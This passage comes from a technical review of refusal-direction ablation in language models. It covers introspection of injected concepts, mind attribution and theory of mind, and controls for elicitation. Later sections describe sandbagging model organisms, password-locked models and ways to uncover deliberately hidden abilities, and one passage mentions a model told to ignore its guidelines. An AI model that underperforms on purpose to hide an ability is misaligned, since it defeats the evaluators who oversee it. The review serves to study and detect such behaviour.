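If they are right, "latent" describes only part of the result. The gates were already working in the original model, but an evidence channel that the original never uses might not count as latent, even if all its components were present, because those components may respond to injections only once ablation has altered the activations. Ablation would then have created a new route, like the howl of Gregory's radio. Finding that the same channels respond to injections in the original model, but have too little effect to change its answer, would be much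 better evidence that ablation releases an existing ability.

### Does an injection simply favour "yes"?

A more basic objection applies even to the original model. The disturbance caused by an injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Control trials can't rule this out, because they involve no disturbance.

In one model, a general shift towards "Yes" explains all of the apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. It compared the model's answers about injected thoughts with its answers to factual questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injection shifted the model towards "Yes" by almost the same amount on both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999.

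Larger models behave differently. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found that injecting concepts didn't make it say yes more often. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B 100 such questions, and injection never changed a correct no to a yes. In 150 trials, injecting random vectors of the same relative strength never led Gemma to report an injection.

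*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues that detection does not simply depend on how far a vector pushes the model along a single "yes" direction. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections led to detection, even though opposite vectors would push the model in opposite ways along any single direction. The researchers also found that resetting the 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" made almost no difference.

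These replies work for the original Gemma but don't necessarily apply to the ablated one. If ablation weakens the model's tendency to say no, an injection too weak to make the original model falsely say yes might still make the ablated one do so. The 7.3% false positive rate can't rule this out, because it comes from trials without an injection. To test it, someone would have to ask the ablated model unrelated questions while injecting concepts.

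Researchers also disagree about what the models are detecting. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can notice that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections, but questions whether they represent their own states or only notice and report irregularities. Detecting that something is odd could be a real latent ability, but a much narrower one than self-knowledge.

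### Eliciting detection without removing refusal

If the original model has a hidden ability, other methods should be able to bring it out. The researchers tried one by training a bias vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations on every trial, to make Gemma answer the injection question correctly. On 100 concepts left out of training, it raised detection by 74.7 points and detection with correct identification by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

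The bias vector is the same with and without an injection, so any ability to distinguish the two must come from the model's own weights. Suppose a later unit subtracts 5 from its input and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Its input is 4 with an injection and 1 without. These inputs differ, but both are below 5, so the unit outputs 0 either way. A bias that adds 3 raises the inputs to 7 and 4, and the outputs become 2 and 0. The unit now responds only to the injection, even though the same bias was added in both cases.

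The bias vector result is better evidence of a latent ability than the ablation result, because detection rose without a measured rise in false positives. But the vector also changed how the model reached its answers. The most important gate became less active, and features in the last few layers took over some of its role.

The gain was also narrow. The model's answers on several other tests became about half as long, and its detection rate for text that someone else had put into its replies fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Ablating refusal similarly nearly eliminates the gap that Nguyen and colleagues measured between how often models claim ordinary responses as their own and how often they claim prefilled ones, so neither change makes a model better at reporting on itself in general.

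Preference training, in which a model is shown pairs of answers and trained to favour one of each pair, gives a more specific clue about what limits detection. The researchers trained five instruction-tuned models to prefer answers that affirm having thoughts and internal states over answers that deny them. At strength 2, detection scores rose in all five models when the preferred answers claimed only a functional counterpart to human feelings, and in four when they affirmed internal states directly. False positives stayed near zero in both cases.

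Two other sets of pairs show that style doesn't explain the gain. Training the models to write emotionally made false positives far more common, and training them to be tentative had no effect. The habit of denying inner states seems to suppress some correct reports. But denying inner states is a narrower habit than refusing harmful requests, and ablation may have worked only because the refusal direction overlaps with it.

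*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning might create an ability instead of revealing one. This is a serious concern for the bias vector, which was trained on the detection task itself, but less so for the preference training, which taught the models how to talk about themselves rather than how to notice injections.

### A prompt that brings out detection

Prompts avoid this worry because they don't change the weights. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only from traces in its stored activations.

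With a plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier states, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper, the figures rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. If we treat these probabilities as rates, d' rises from −2.75 − (−2.88) = 0.13 to −0.26 − (−2.41) = 2.15. Under the usual assumptions, a lower threshold for answering "yes" could not by itself have caused this increase.

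The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the activations of an earlier layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Signs of detection appeared around layer 48 of 64 and were strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This is close to what we would expect from a latent ability, where a correct answer forms inside the unmodified model and something weakens it before the output.

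The model could also sometimes identify which concept had been injected. When the researchers asked it to choose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, its answers under the best prompt carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. A general disturbance could not have supplied this information. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors also raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts.

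But the prompt's effect is hard to predict. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model reported an injection in 97% of the trials without one. In Qwen, a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed salient worked best when paired with meaningless filler text. Injection also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that refusal training may explain why the signal weakens in the last layers, but they did not test this.

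Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues show that an intervention that releases correct reports can easily produce false ones too. They computed a direction that separates Gemma's "yes" answers from its "no" answers on injection trials, and added it in a late layer. When the question about injections came before the question about what was in the image, the unmodified model never reported an injection. Adding the direction made it detect and correctly name 38.7% of the concepts, with one false positive in 12 control trials. Under their standard prompt, adding the same direction led to false positives in 83% of control trials. The model reported thoughts about things like apples and happiness that nobody had injected.

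### Models that don't report injections

Information about an injection can also be present in a model that shows no ability to report it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered various parts of the computation in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. But in the two models for which Ferrara calibrated the strength of the changes, a simple classifier applied to the activations identified whether a change had been made with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

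*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) later tested models with an injected vector that represented pain. Some of the models carried an add-on that directly removes the trained habit of saying that an AI doesn't feel. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the add-on shifted answers towards one non-emotional option, even when nothing had been injected, and did not make the model name the pain. So removing denial can change what a model says about itself without making its reports more accurate, and Gemma's result may depend on detection mechanisms that many other models lack.

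### Did refusal training hide it?

Gemma's base model apparently could not detect injected concepts, which weakens the claim that refusal training hid an ability the model already had. The base model reported an injection in 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4, and in 42.3% of control trials, so its d' was about zero. The gates also responded much more weakly to injections in the base model. Lindsey likewise found that none of the base models in that study did better than chance.

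OLMo-3.1-32B's developers released copies of the model from each stage of training, which helps to show when detection appears. The base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, couldn't tell injection trials from control trials, but the model after preference training could. The researchers reproduced the change by training on 5,000 random preference pairs from the developers' data, which raised detection minus false positives from −11.5 to 14.4 points. When they shuffled which answer in each pair was the preferred one, the score was 0.6, within the noise.

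They also left out one type of data at a time. Leaving out the safety data gave a score of 11.5, slightly lower than with all the data, though the difference is within the noise. If learning to refuse at this stage had suppressed detection, the score should have risen. This is only weak evidence against suppression, because OLMo had already learned some refusals in the previous stage and was also the model in which ablation helped least.

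Lindsey's study includes a closer approximation to a model that never learned to refuse. Anthropic's unreleased "helpful-only" versions of Claude share a base model with the public versions but were trained differently afterward, with the intention of avoiding refusals. Some older public models were reluctant to take part in the test, and their helpful-only versions did better. But several helpful-only versions often reported injections in control trials. These versions also had less training in honesty, so refusals may not explain the whole difference.

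The evidence from Gemma and OLMo therefore fits an account in which later training taught the models to say no when no concept had been injected. This made their reports informative, but the training also made Gemma so cautious that it missed many weak injections. Ablation undid part of that caution. On this account, the ability is latent in the instruction-tuned model, but refusal training did not hide an ability that the base model already had.

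Base models may still have more of the mechanisms needed for detection than their yes-or-no answers suggest. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the base model OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. With a very strong disturbance at the first layer, the model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. With the disturbance six layers later, accuracy was 37.7%. A simple classifier could locate the disturbance better than chance even in a network with random weights, so the presence of this information in a model is weak evidence that the model can detect the disturbance. But OLMo's correct answers show that it could use the information without any later training.

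A test like this also avoids the threshold problem, because a model choosing one of nine sentences can't improve its score by saying yes more often. If ablating refusal made Gemma better at this test, the gain in sensitivity would no longer depend on the number of control trials.

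## Does the ablation show that reasoning about minds is separate from what refusal training suppresses?

Ablation can change what a model says about a subject without changing how well it reasons about it. Two papers by one research group, mostly at Google, describe a possible example. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* appeared in March 2026, and *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) added experiments on the same three models in July. The researchers conclude in both papers that safety training makes models less willing to say that they and other non-human things have minds, but leaves their ability to reason about people's minds intact. If they are right, refusal training had not suppressed any social reasoning that ablation could restore.

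### Reasoning about minds and attributing them

Theory of mind is the ability to predict and explain behaviour by working out what people believe, want or intend. One of the tests, MoToMQA, includes a story in which Arthur notices that Charles keeps speaking for Marta, a shy new designer, in meetings. Arthur suggests that she raise it with HR. The theory-of-mind question is whether Arthur wanted to help Marta. A control question is only about a fact from the story, such as whether Arthur told her to go to HR. MoToMQA has 70 questions of each kind. Another test, HI-ToM, has 200 questions about people who move objects between containers and tell one another about it.

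Mind attribution means saying how much of a mind something has. The researchers measured it with a questionnaire originally written for people, which asks, for example, to what extent the ocean has consciousness or a car has free will. Answers run from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). In five more questions, they asked the model whether it is conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it has a soul.

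Researchers dispute whether language models have theory of mind at all, as *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) notes. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues object that the usual tests don't check for a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. A language model could therefore score as well after ablation as before without reasoning about minds.

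### What the ablation changed

The researchers ablated the refusal direction in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In July they also tried adding a "consciousness vector" to the original models. This is the difference between a model's average activations on text that affirms being conscious and on text that denies it. The table gives average ratings, with those of 500 US residents for comparison:

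| Mind attributed to | Original | Refusal direction ablated | Consciousness vector added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | not asked |

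Ablation also raised belief in God from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale, and belief in things like ghosts and witches from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Kim and colleagues describe the ablated models as more human-like. The models' answers to 95 questions from a large American social survey moved closer to people's, but in the table, only their ratings of animals did. The original models already rated chatbots, technology and natural things almost exactly as people do, and ablation pushed those ratings well past people's.

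The rise also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemma-2-2B's average rating on the five questions about itself rose from 1.6 to 7.6, Llama's from 4.7 to 6.0, and Gemma-2-9B's from 0.0 to 0.8. About three-quarters of the total rise comes from Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. In Gemma-2-9B, most of the rise comes from the question about being an agent, which the researchers define as having belief-like and desire-like states that explain one's actions. That model's rating for being conscious rose from 0.00 to 0.15.

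The effect was more even across models in March, when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The gains were 1.3 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.8 for Gemma-2-9B. But the answer format could matter a great deal. Ablation raised Gemma-2-2B's belief in God by 6 points out of 10 when the model wrote out its reasoning, but had no effect on that belief when it answered directly.

### Are higher ratings the same as different beliefs?

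Ablation may simply have made the models more likely to give high ratings. The main evidence against this is that their ratings of humans hardly rose, but those ratings started at 7.00 out of 10 and could rise by at most 3 points. Ablation closed 19% of the gap between the original rating and 10 for humans, compared with 22% for technology, 26% for animals and 33% for the model itself. These differences are modest, and the estimated change for humans is imprecise (95% interval −0.5 to +1.5 points). A general shift towards higher ratings would produce much the same pattern.

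The consciousness vector seems to have an even less specific effect. With it, the models rated everything at about 7, so they credited a television or a car with nearly as much of a mind as a person.

Some details don't fit this explanation. The original models believed about equally in telepathy and the Loch Ness monster (1.23 and 1.25), but ablation raised belief in telepathy by 0.41 and in the monster by only 0.10. So the content of a question made some difference. To find out how much, the researchers could have asked the ablated models for ratings that have nothing to do with minds, such as how far the average car is made of wood.

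Response habits of this kind are common in language models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five models in several forms. In English, every model chose the second of two options more often when the choice was reworded as a yes-or-no question in which "no" meant the second option. Four of the five also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. If ablation weakens such a lean, ratings could rise without any change in what the model represents as true. Ablation also made Gemma much more likely to report an injection on the concept-injection test.

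A changed habit would also explain why accuracy stayed the same. Suppose half the statements in a true-or-false test are true, and a model accepts 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, so it scores 80%. If the model then becomes more likely to accept statements, but no better or worse at telling true from false, it might accept 88% of the true ones and 31% of the false ones. It would answer "true" about 60% of the time instead of 50%, but its score would fall only to 78.5%. The same change could add several points to a rating that has no right answer.

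This makes the dissociation weaker evidence than it sounds. It is a single dissociation, and a small disturbance can shift an opinion rating, whereas a test score falls only if correct answers become wrong. Almost any mild disturbance might therefore change opinion ratings and leave test scores unchanged.

Neither paper reports ablating a random direction, which would test this. The control matters because Nguyen and colleagues found that random directions can sometimes have as large an effect as the refusal direction.

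### No significant effect is not the same as no effect

Both papers report that ablation made no statistically significant difference to theory-of-mind scores. This means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced the differences they saw. It doesn't mean that the true effect is zero, or even small. For that, we need the interval of effects that are compatible with the data. Kim and colleagues give intervals for July, and those for March follow from the standard errors in the March paper (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors):

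| Test | Experiment | Change in score after ablation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-ToM | March, with written reasoning | −4.17 | −9.1 to +0.8 |
| HI-ToM | March, direct answers | +2.00 | −1.7 to +5.7 |
| HI-ToM | July, direct answers | +0.17 | −1.8 to +2.1 |
| MoToMQA | March, with written reasoning | +2.38 | −5.0 to +9.7 |
| MoToMQA | March, direct answers | −3.33 | −10.2 to +3.5 |
| MoToMQA | July, direct answers | −1.43 | −6.0 to +3.2 |

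For the first row, the March paper gives a p-value of .063, which implies a slightly narrower interval of −8.6 to +0.2. Under either interval, the data are compatible with a loss of 8 points but not with a gain of more than 1 point, so they are a poor basis for saying that ablation leaves theory of mind intact.

A better way to argue for "no effect" is to decide in advance what range of changes would be unimportant, then check that the whole interval lies inside it. If changes of up to 3 points don't matter, the July result for HI-ToM passes and is good evidence that ablation hardly affects direct answers on that test. None of the other rows passes. MoToMQA is too short to help much, since each of its 70 questions is worth 1.4 points. In March, with written reasoning, Llama got 6 fewer questions right on MoToMQA after ablation and Gemma-2-2B got 7 more, and even the difference between those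 two changes was not significant.

The March paper reports one significant difference within MoToMQA, on sixth-order questions, which involve a chain of six mental states (what one person thinks another believes a third wants, and so on). But the test covers five orders, and with five comparisons there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed.

The estimates for HI-ToM probably differ mainly because the models used written reasoning in some tests and not in others. The July methods section describes written reasoning, but the note to the results table says that the models answered without it. The March experiments support this explanation, since the same models lost 4 points with written reasoning and gained 2 without it, although the difference between those results is only borderline significant. It also fits the losses in *Where Do Reasoning Models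 Refuse?*, where ablated models did worse on tests that required long reasoning. Gemma-2-9B had the largest loss on HI-ToM, 8 points with written reasoning compared with 1.5 without. The reassuring July figure therefore doesn't show whether ablation harms longer reasoning about minds, which is closer to what "reasoning" usually means.

Given the July interval, ablation is also unlikely to have improved direct answers to HI-ToM by more than about 2 points, so these models show no sign of a large ability that refusal training was suppressing.

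### The evidence from directions

The case for a dissociation rests on scores and on a comparison of directions in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. The researchers computed a safety direction from refusals and acceptances of harmful requests, a mind-attribution direction from answers that affirm or deny that things have minds, and a theory-of-mind direction from correct and incorrect answers to MoToMQA.

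| Angle with the safety direction, averaged over layers | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | 100° | 110° |
| Consciousness vector | 94° | 100° |
| Theory of mind | 86° | 86° |

An angle above 90° means that the direction for attributing a mind points partly away from refusal, so the direction for denying one points partly towards it. By the cos²θ formula, deleting the refusal direction removes about 12% of the squared length of the mind-attribution direction, which lies at 110° to it, but less than 1% of that of the theory-of-mind direction, which lies at 86°. This difference predicts the observed result and may explain why ablation changes ratings but not test scores.

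The best-controlled part of the argument is a placebo comparison that kept the same subjects but replaced the mental properties with physical or functional ones, such as a robot's durability instead of its consciousness. The angle for these questions didn't shift significantly, so mentioning robots and animals isn't enough to explain the result.

This evidence still comes from one model, and its safety direction was derived from replies, whereas the ablated direction was derived from requests. The very small p-values come from treating Llama's 32 layers as separate observations, although most of each layer's activations carry over from the one before. Instruction tuning also moved some directions unrelated to minds. In March, a comparison using unrelated topics shifted about two-thirds as far as mind attribution did, in the opposite direction. The theory-of-mind angle did change at the last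 layer, from 85° to 77°.

### What the consciousness vector adds

Adding the consciousness vector raised the same ratings roughly twice as much as ablation did. Kim and colleagues say this suggests that ablation may work partly by changing how a model represents its own consciousness, though they say they have not shown this.

The size of the effect on self-attribution is not very informative, because the researchers chose the vector's strength partly by that effect. They kept only settings that raised self-attribution by 2 to 7 points, and ranked them by a score that favoured larger rises. Šekrst (2026) adds in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a vector built from affirmations and denials of consciousness will naturally produce affirmations. This result shows that the report depends on the model's representation of that report, but shows nothing about any state the report describes. The effect's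 spread to animals, the ocean and God is more informative, since the researchers did not select for it, but a general push towards high ratings could explain that too.

The vector also provides evidence against the dissociation. It lowered HI-ToM scores by 6.83 points (interval −10.1 to −3.5), although the July abstract says the shifts occur without impairing theory of mind. General damage may be part of the cause, because the researchers allowed settings that lowered scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, by up to 4 points. But MMLU scores fell by only 2.11 points, and scores on the factual questions in MoToMQA fell by 0.48.

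Kim and colleagues also mention that when they began the study, every model they tried got worse at theory of mind when they suppressed its claims of consciousness. This changed as developers released new models. The researchers present no data on the earlier models, but if the observation is right, the separation depends on how developers trained certain models, and other language models may not have it.

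### Does an ablated model show what came before safety training?

Both papers treat the difference between the original and ablated models as the effect of safety training. That would be correct only if ablation undid the training. It doesn't, and Gemma's base and ablated models behaved quite differently on the concept-injection test.

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to compare claims about an inner life in 67 pairs of base models and their trained versions. Training raised claims of warmth, absorption and meaning in 62 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claims of distress, loss of control and personal flaws changed by only 0.04 on average, with large rises at some companies and large falls at others. These questions differ from Kim and colleagues' questions about consciousness and souls,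 but training clearly doesn't reduce all claims about an inner life. Higher ratings after ablation therefore needn't be a return to an earlier state.

There may have been no earlier state for ablation to restore. Šekrst followed a small OLMo model through its training and found that the base version rarely spoke as an AI, and that 74% of the cases where it did came from prompts asking it to continue a story about a chatbot. When asked whether it is conscious, a base model tends to continue the text as a human speaker would. The trained version denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said that it was conscious in 19 of 25.

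The denials can be traced to training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs less than once per billion tokens in the web text that Šekrst searched, but roughly 2,600 times per billion in the example conversations used to teach OLMo to be an assistant. This matters for the March paper's claim that models deny having minds as an unintended result of training against malicious use. The paper's evidence is that nearly all of the 260 harmful requests used to find the refusal direction had nothing to do with machine minds. But Llama and Gemma did not learn from those requests. If their developers also used example conversations full of denials, the models were directly taught to deny having minds, and ablation may weaken those denials because they resemble refusals.

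There is some evidence from other models against the idea that the original models privately represent themselves as conscious and have learned not to say so. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for such a hidden belief in several models, including Qwen3-32B. They trained classifiers to estimate from a model's activations whether it takes "yes" to be the true answer, whatever it actually says. Their most reliable classifier indicated that Qwen took "yes" to be true when it denied knowing about subjects such as fraud, but not when it denied being sentient. Two other classifiers gave less clear results, and training could have changed the underlying representation along with the answers.

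The simplest check would be to give the questionnaire to the base models. Kim and colleagues used the base version of Llama to measure angles but report no ratings from it.

### What would complete the double dissociation

Kim and colleagues have shown, at most, that one intervention changes mind attribution without impairing theory of mind. They have not shown the reverse, that an intervention can lower theory-of-mind scores without changing mind attribution. Ablating their theory-of-mind direction is an obvious candidate for that test. If the two abilities are separate, the ablation should lower scores on MoToMQA's questions about mental states but not on the factual questions about the same stories, and self-attribution should stay within a range the researchers fix beforehand.

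The first half also needs firmer support from a longer test that includes written reasoning and in which the whole interval for the change in score lies close to zero. So far, the consciousness vector is the only intervention in either paper that clearly lowered a theory-of-mind score, and it also produced the largest rise in self-attribution.

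## Which controls would tell a released ability from a changed model?

If a model scores higher after ablation, the ablation may have released an ability, made the model readier to answer, changed its disposition, opened a new route or affected only the scoring. These explanations predict different results when researchers vary the edit, the questions or the scoring:

| Control | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
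|---|---|---|
| Ablate random directions, matched in size and disturbance | The score rises as much | The gain isn't specific to refusal |
| Remove the component in graded doses | The gain appears only at extreme doses | Unfamiliar activations opened a new route |
| Put the component back at its harmless average | The gain disappears | The gain came from leaving the model's normal range |
| Ask questions that give no occasion to refuse | The gain disappears | The model only refused less |
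| Make both models answer every question | The original catches up | The model became readier to answer |
| Add trials where the right response is "no" or "none" | False alarms rise too | A lower threshold or a changed disposition |
| Test other abilities for equivalence, with a margin fixed in advance | Other scores change by more than the margin | A general change in the model |
| Give both models identical text and score them alike | The gain disappears | A fault such as an outdated chat template |

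For graded doses, researchers can remove only a fraction λ of the component:

x' = x − λr̂(r̂ᵀx)

Here λ = 0 is the original model and λ = 1 is full ablation. If the refusal signal was suppressing an ability, removing half of the signal should usually produce part of the gain.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding and deleting directions as complementary tests. If a gain depends on deleting a component, it should disappear when the component is restored. But restoring exactly what each activation lost recreates the original model, so the gain is bound to disappear. Adding one fixed amount to every activation, such as the component's average on harmless prompts, is a real test because it does not recreate the original model.

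### Random directions need to match in more than size

Activations usually have a much smaller component along a random direction than along the refusal direction, so ablating a random direction removes less. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting a random vector of the same length as the component that refusal ablation removes. Even then, two edits of equal length can affect the model's output very differently.

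The usual measure of this disturbance is the KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities before and after an edit. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. An edit that changes these to 60% and 40% has a KL divergence of about 0.02, and one that changes them to 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.51. It would be unfair to compare a refusal edit that causes the larger change with a random edit that causes the smaller one.

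Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, added directions for seven behaviours, including refusal, to four models and compared them with three controls. One was a random direction of the same length, and another disturbed unrelated outputs by the same amount. The third came from the same examples with their labels shuffled, so it reflected the kind of text in the examples but not the behaviour. The real directions had substantially larger effects than all three controls.

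Raj also chose each layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them on another without further changes. Of the settings that seemed to lower scores on three ability tests by at most 1 percentage point, only 37.5% kept their effect and stayed within that limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. An ablation chosen as the best of several can likewise lose its gain on new questions.

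A random-direction control should also be run more than once. The one by Itai and colleagues showed no clear effect on how often the model declined to answer, but it used a single generation run, so it can't show how much the result varies between runs.

### Models that are known to hide an ability

Researchers can check whether a method releases hidden abilities by trying it on a model known to have a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each one to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated one with about 1 billion parameters unless the prompt contained the password.

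They say that a model has an ability if a reasonable prompt can bring it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. Their password contains no mathematics, so a higher score with the password shows that the model already had the ability.

Fine-tuning the locked models on a single good answer often recovered most of their hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples.

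Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, released hidden abilities by changing one direction at one layer. Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance. They took three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and made them underperform on science questions by instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then set the activation along one direction to its average when the model was answering honestly, and measured

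recovery = (score after the edit − locked score)/(honest score − locked score)

If a model scores 50% when locked, 58% when honest and 56% after the edit, the edit has recovered 6 of the 8 lost percentage points, or 75%. The median recovery was 96%, and 28 of 33 runs passed the researchers' threshold of 70%.

Editing a single direction can release a real hidden ability. But Tan and colleagues computed their direction by comparing the same model when it was hiding the ability and when it wasn't. A refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it may not control a hidden ability.

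The edit also failed in all 15 models with another kind of lock, which changes the whole activation at many layers. Even with simpler locks, editing many layers at once recovered less than editing the best single layer in 11 of the 33 runs. Refusal ablation usually acts at every layer, so it could miss an ability that a more selective edit would release.

Another experiment tested whether removing refusals releases an ability hidden by something other than refusal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build five models, two of which secretly underperformed, and another team try to identify those two. The second team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but no model's scores improved, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had seen gains from such training, often using examples closer to the tests.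 The result shows that an ability can stay hidden after refusals are removed. But these models didn't hide their ability by refusing, so removing refusals might still release an ability that refusal itself hides.

Artificial locks may also be easier to break than natural ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erased most of the behaviours researchers had built into test models. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

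### Why random noise can release an ability

Random disturbance normally makes a model worse, but it can help if the mechanism that hides an ability is more fragile than the ability. Suppose one unit blocks good answers whenever its input is above 5, and its input is 5.2. The ability depends on another unit that works only when its input is above 5, and that input is normally 12. A disturbance that lowers both inputs by 0.5 turns off the block and leaves the ability intact.

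Researchers have seen this in models that deliberately underperform. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding random noise to such a model's weights sometimes raised its score but tended to make ordinary models worse. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to underperform on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Noise raised average accuracy by 9 to 29 points in three models and lowered it by about 1 point in the fourth.

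But improvement under noise is an unreliable sign of a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where their models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. At those ratios, a score of 50% would rise to 54.7% and 51.9%, respectively. Choosing the best noise level also inflates both ratios.

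Fine-tuning can have a similar nonspecific effect. Greenblatt and colleagues found that some locked models scored slightly higher after training on a few of the weak model's poor answers. The models could learn little from these answers, so the training had probably disrupted the lock.

This complicates the random-direction control. If random directions raise a score as much as the refusal direction does, the gain isn't specific to refusal, but the original model may still have had a hidden ability. Tan and colleagues, for example, unlocked models by inserting the attention data that a password would have produced, and data from a wrong password in the same format worked equally well. Someone who treated the wrong password as a control might have concluded that nothing was hidden, even though the models had the ability.

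To tell whether random edits release a hidden ability or improve the model generally, researchers can apply the same edits to a copy in which the ability is already available, such as a password-locked model that has been given its password. The edits are releasing the ability if the score rises only in the locked copy, but not if it rises equally in both.

Niyigaba and colleagues used a similar check when they ablated selected attention heads. They compared honest with deliberately poor performance in the same models and found that the ablation recovered some of the accuracy lost to deliberate underperformance, while lowering honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The selected heads also beat the average of 20 random sets under each of three kinds of matching. Beating an average is fairly easy, so the result would be more convincing if the selected heads had beaten all 20 sets.

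### Why agreement between different methods matters

No elicitation method works on every kind of lock. Niyigaba and colleagues tested the same methods on a Mistral model instructed to underperform and on another that had a password lock in its weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Instructed to underperform | Password-locked |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | 30.75 | 50.27 |
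| Five solved examples in the prompt | 15.58 | 51.35 |
| Random noise in the weights | 33.00 | 15.51 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 68.05 | 17.78 |

The first model scored 24.25% before any of these methods, so the solved examples lowered its score. The methods that worked best on one model did poorly on the other. So if ablation fails to raise a score, that is weak evidence that the model has no hidden ability.

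Each method can also produce a misleading gain. A prompt can contain hints, fine-tuning can add the ability, and ablation can cause the model to use a computation that the original never uses. A very large gain from one method doesn't rule out such an error and may even be a sign of it. If a prompt, slight ablation and a few training examples all improve answers to the same questions, three different errors would have to produce the same result for the gains to be misleading. Usually, a simpler explanation is that the original model already had the ability.

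Fine-tuning is the method most likely to add a new ability. One model in the auditing game scored 13 points higher on a set of computer-security puzzles when given its password, but training on one correct example raised its score by about 36 points. By Tan and colleagues' measure, that is a recovery of about 280% (36/13). Unless the password released only a small part of the hidden ability, most of the gain must have come from something other than releasing it. The same training method also raised the score of a model with no hidden ability by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. In noughts and crosses, it brought most models to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

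A model is less likely to have learned an ability during training if its answers afterward are better than the examples it was trained on. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combined fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, this recovered 88% to 99% of full performance even with a very weak supervisor. The model could not have copied the stronger answers from its examples, but reinforcement learning could have taught it to produce them.

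### How to show that nothing else changed

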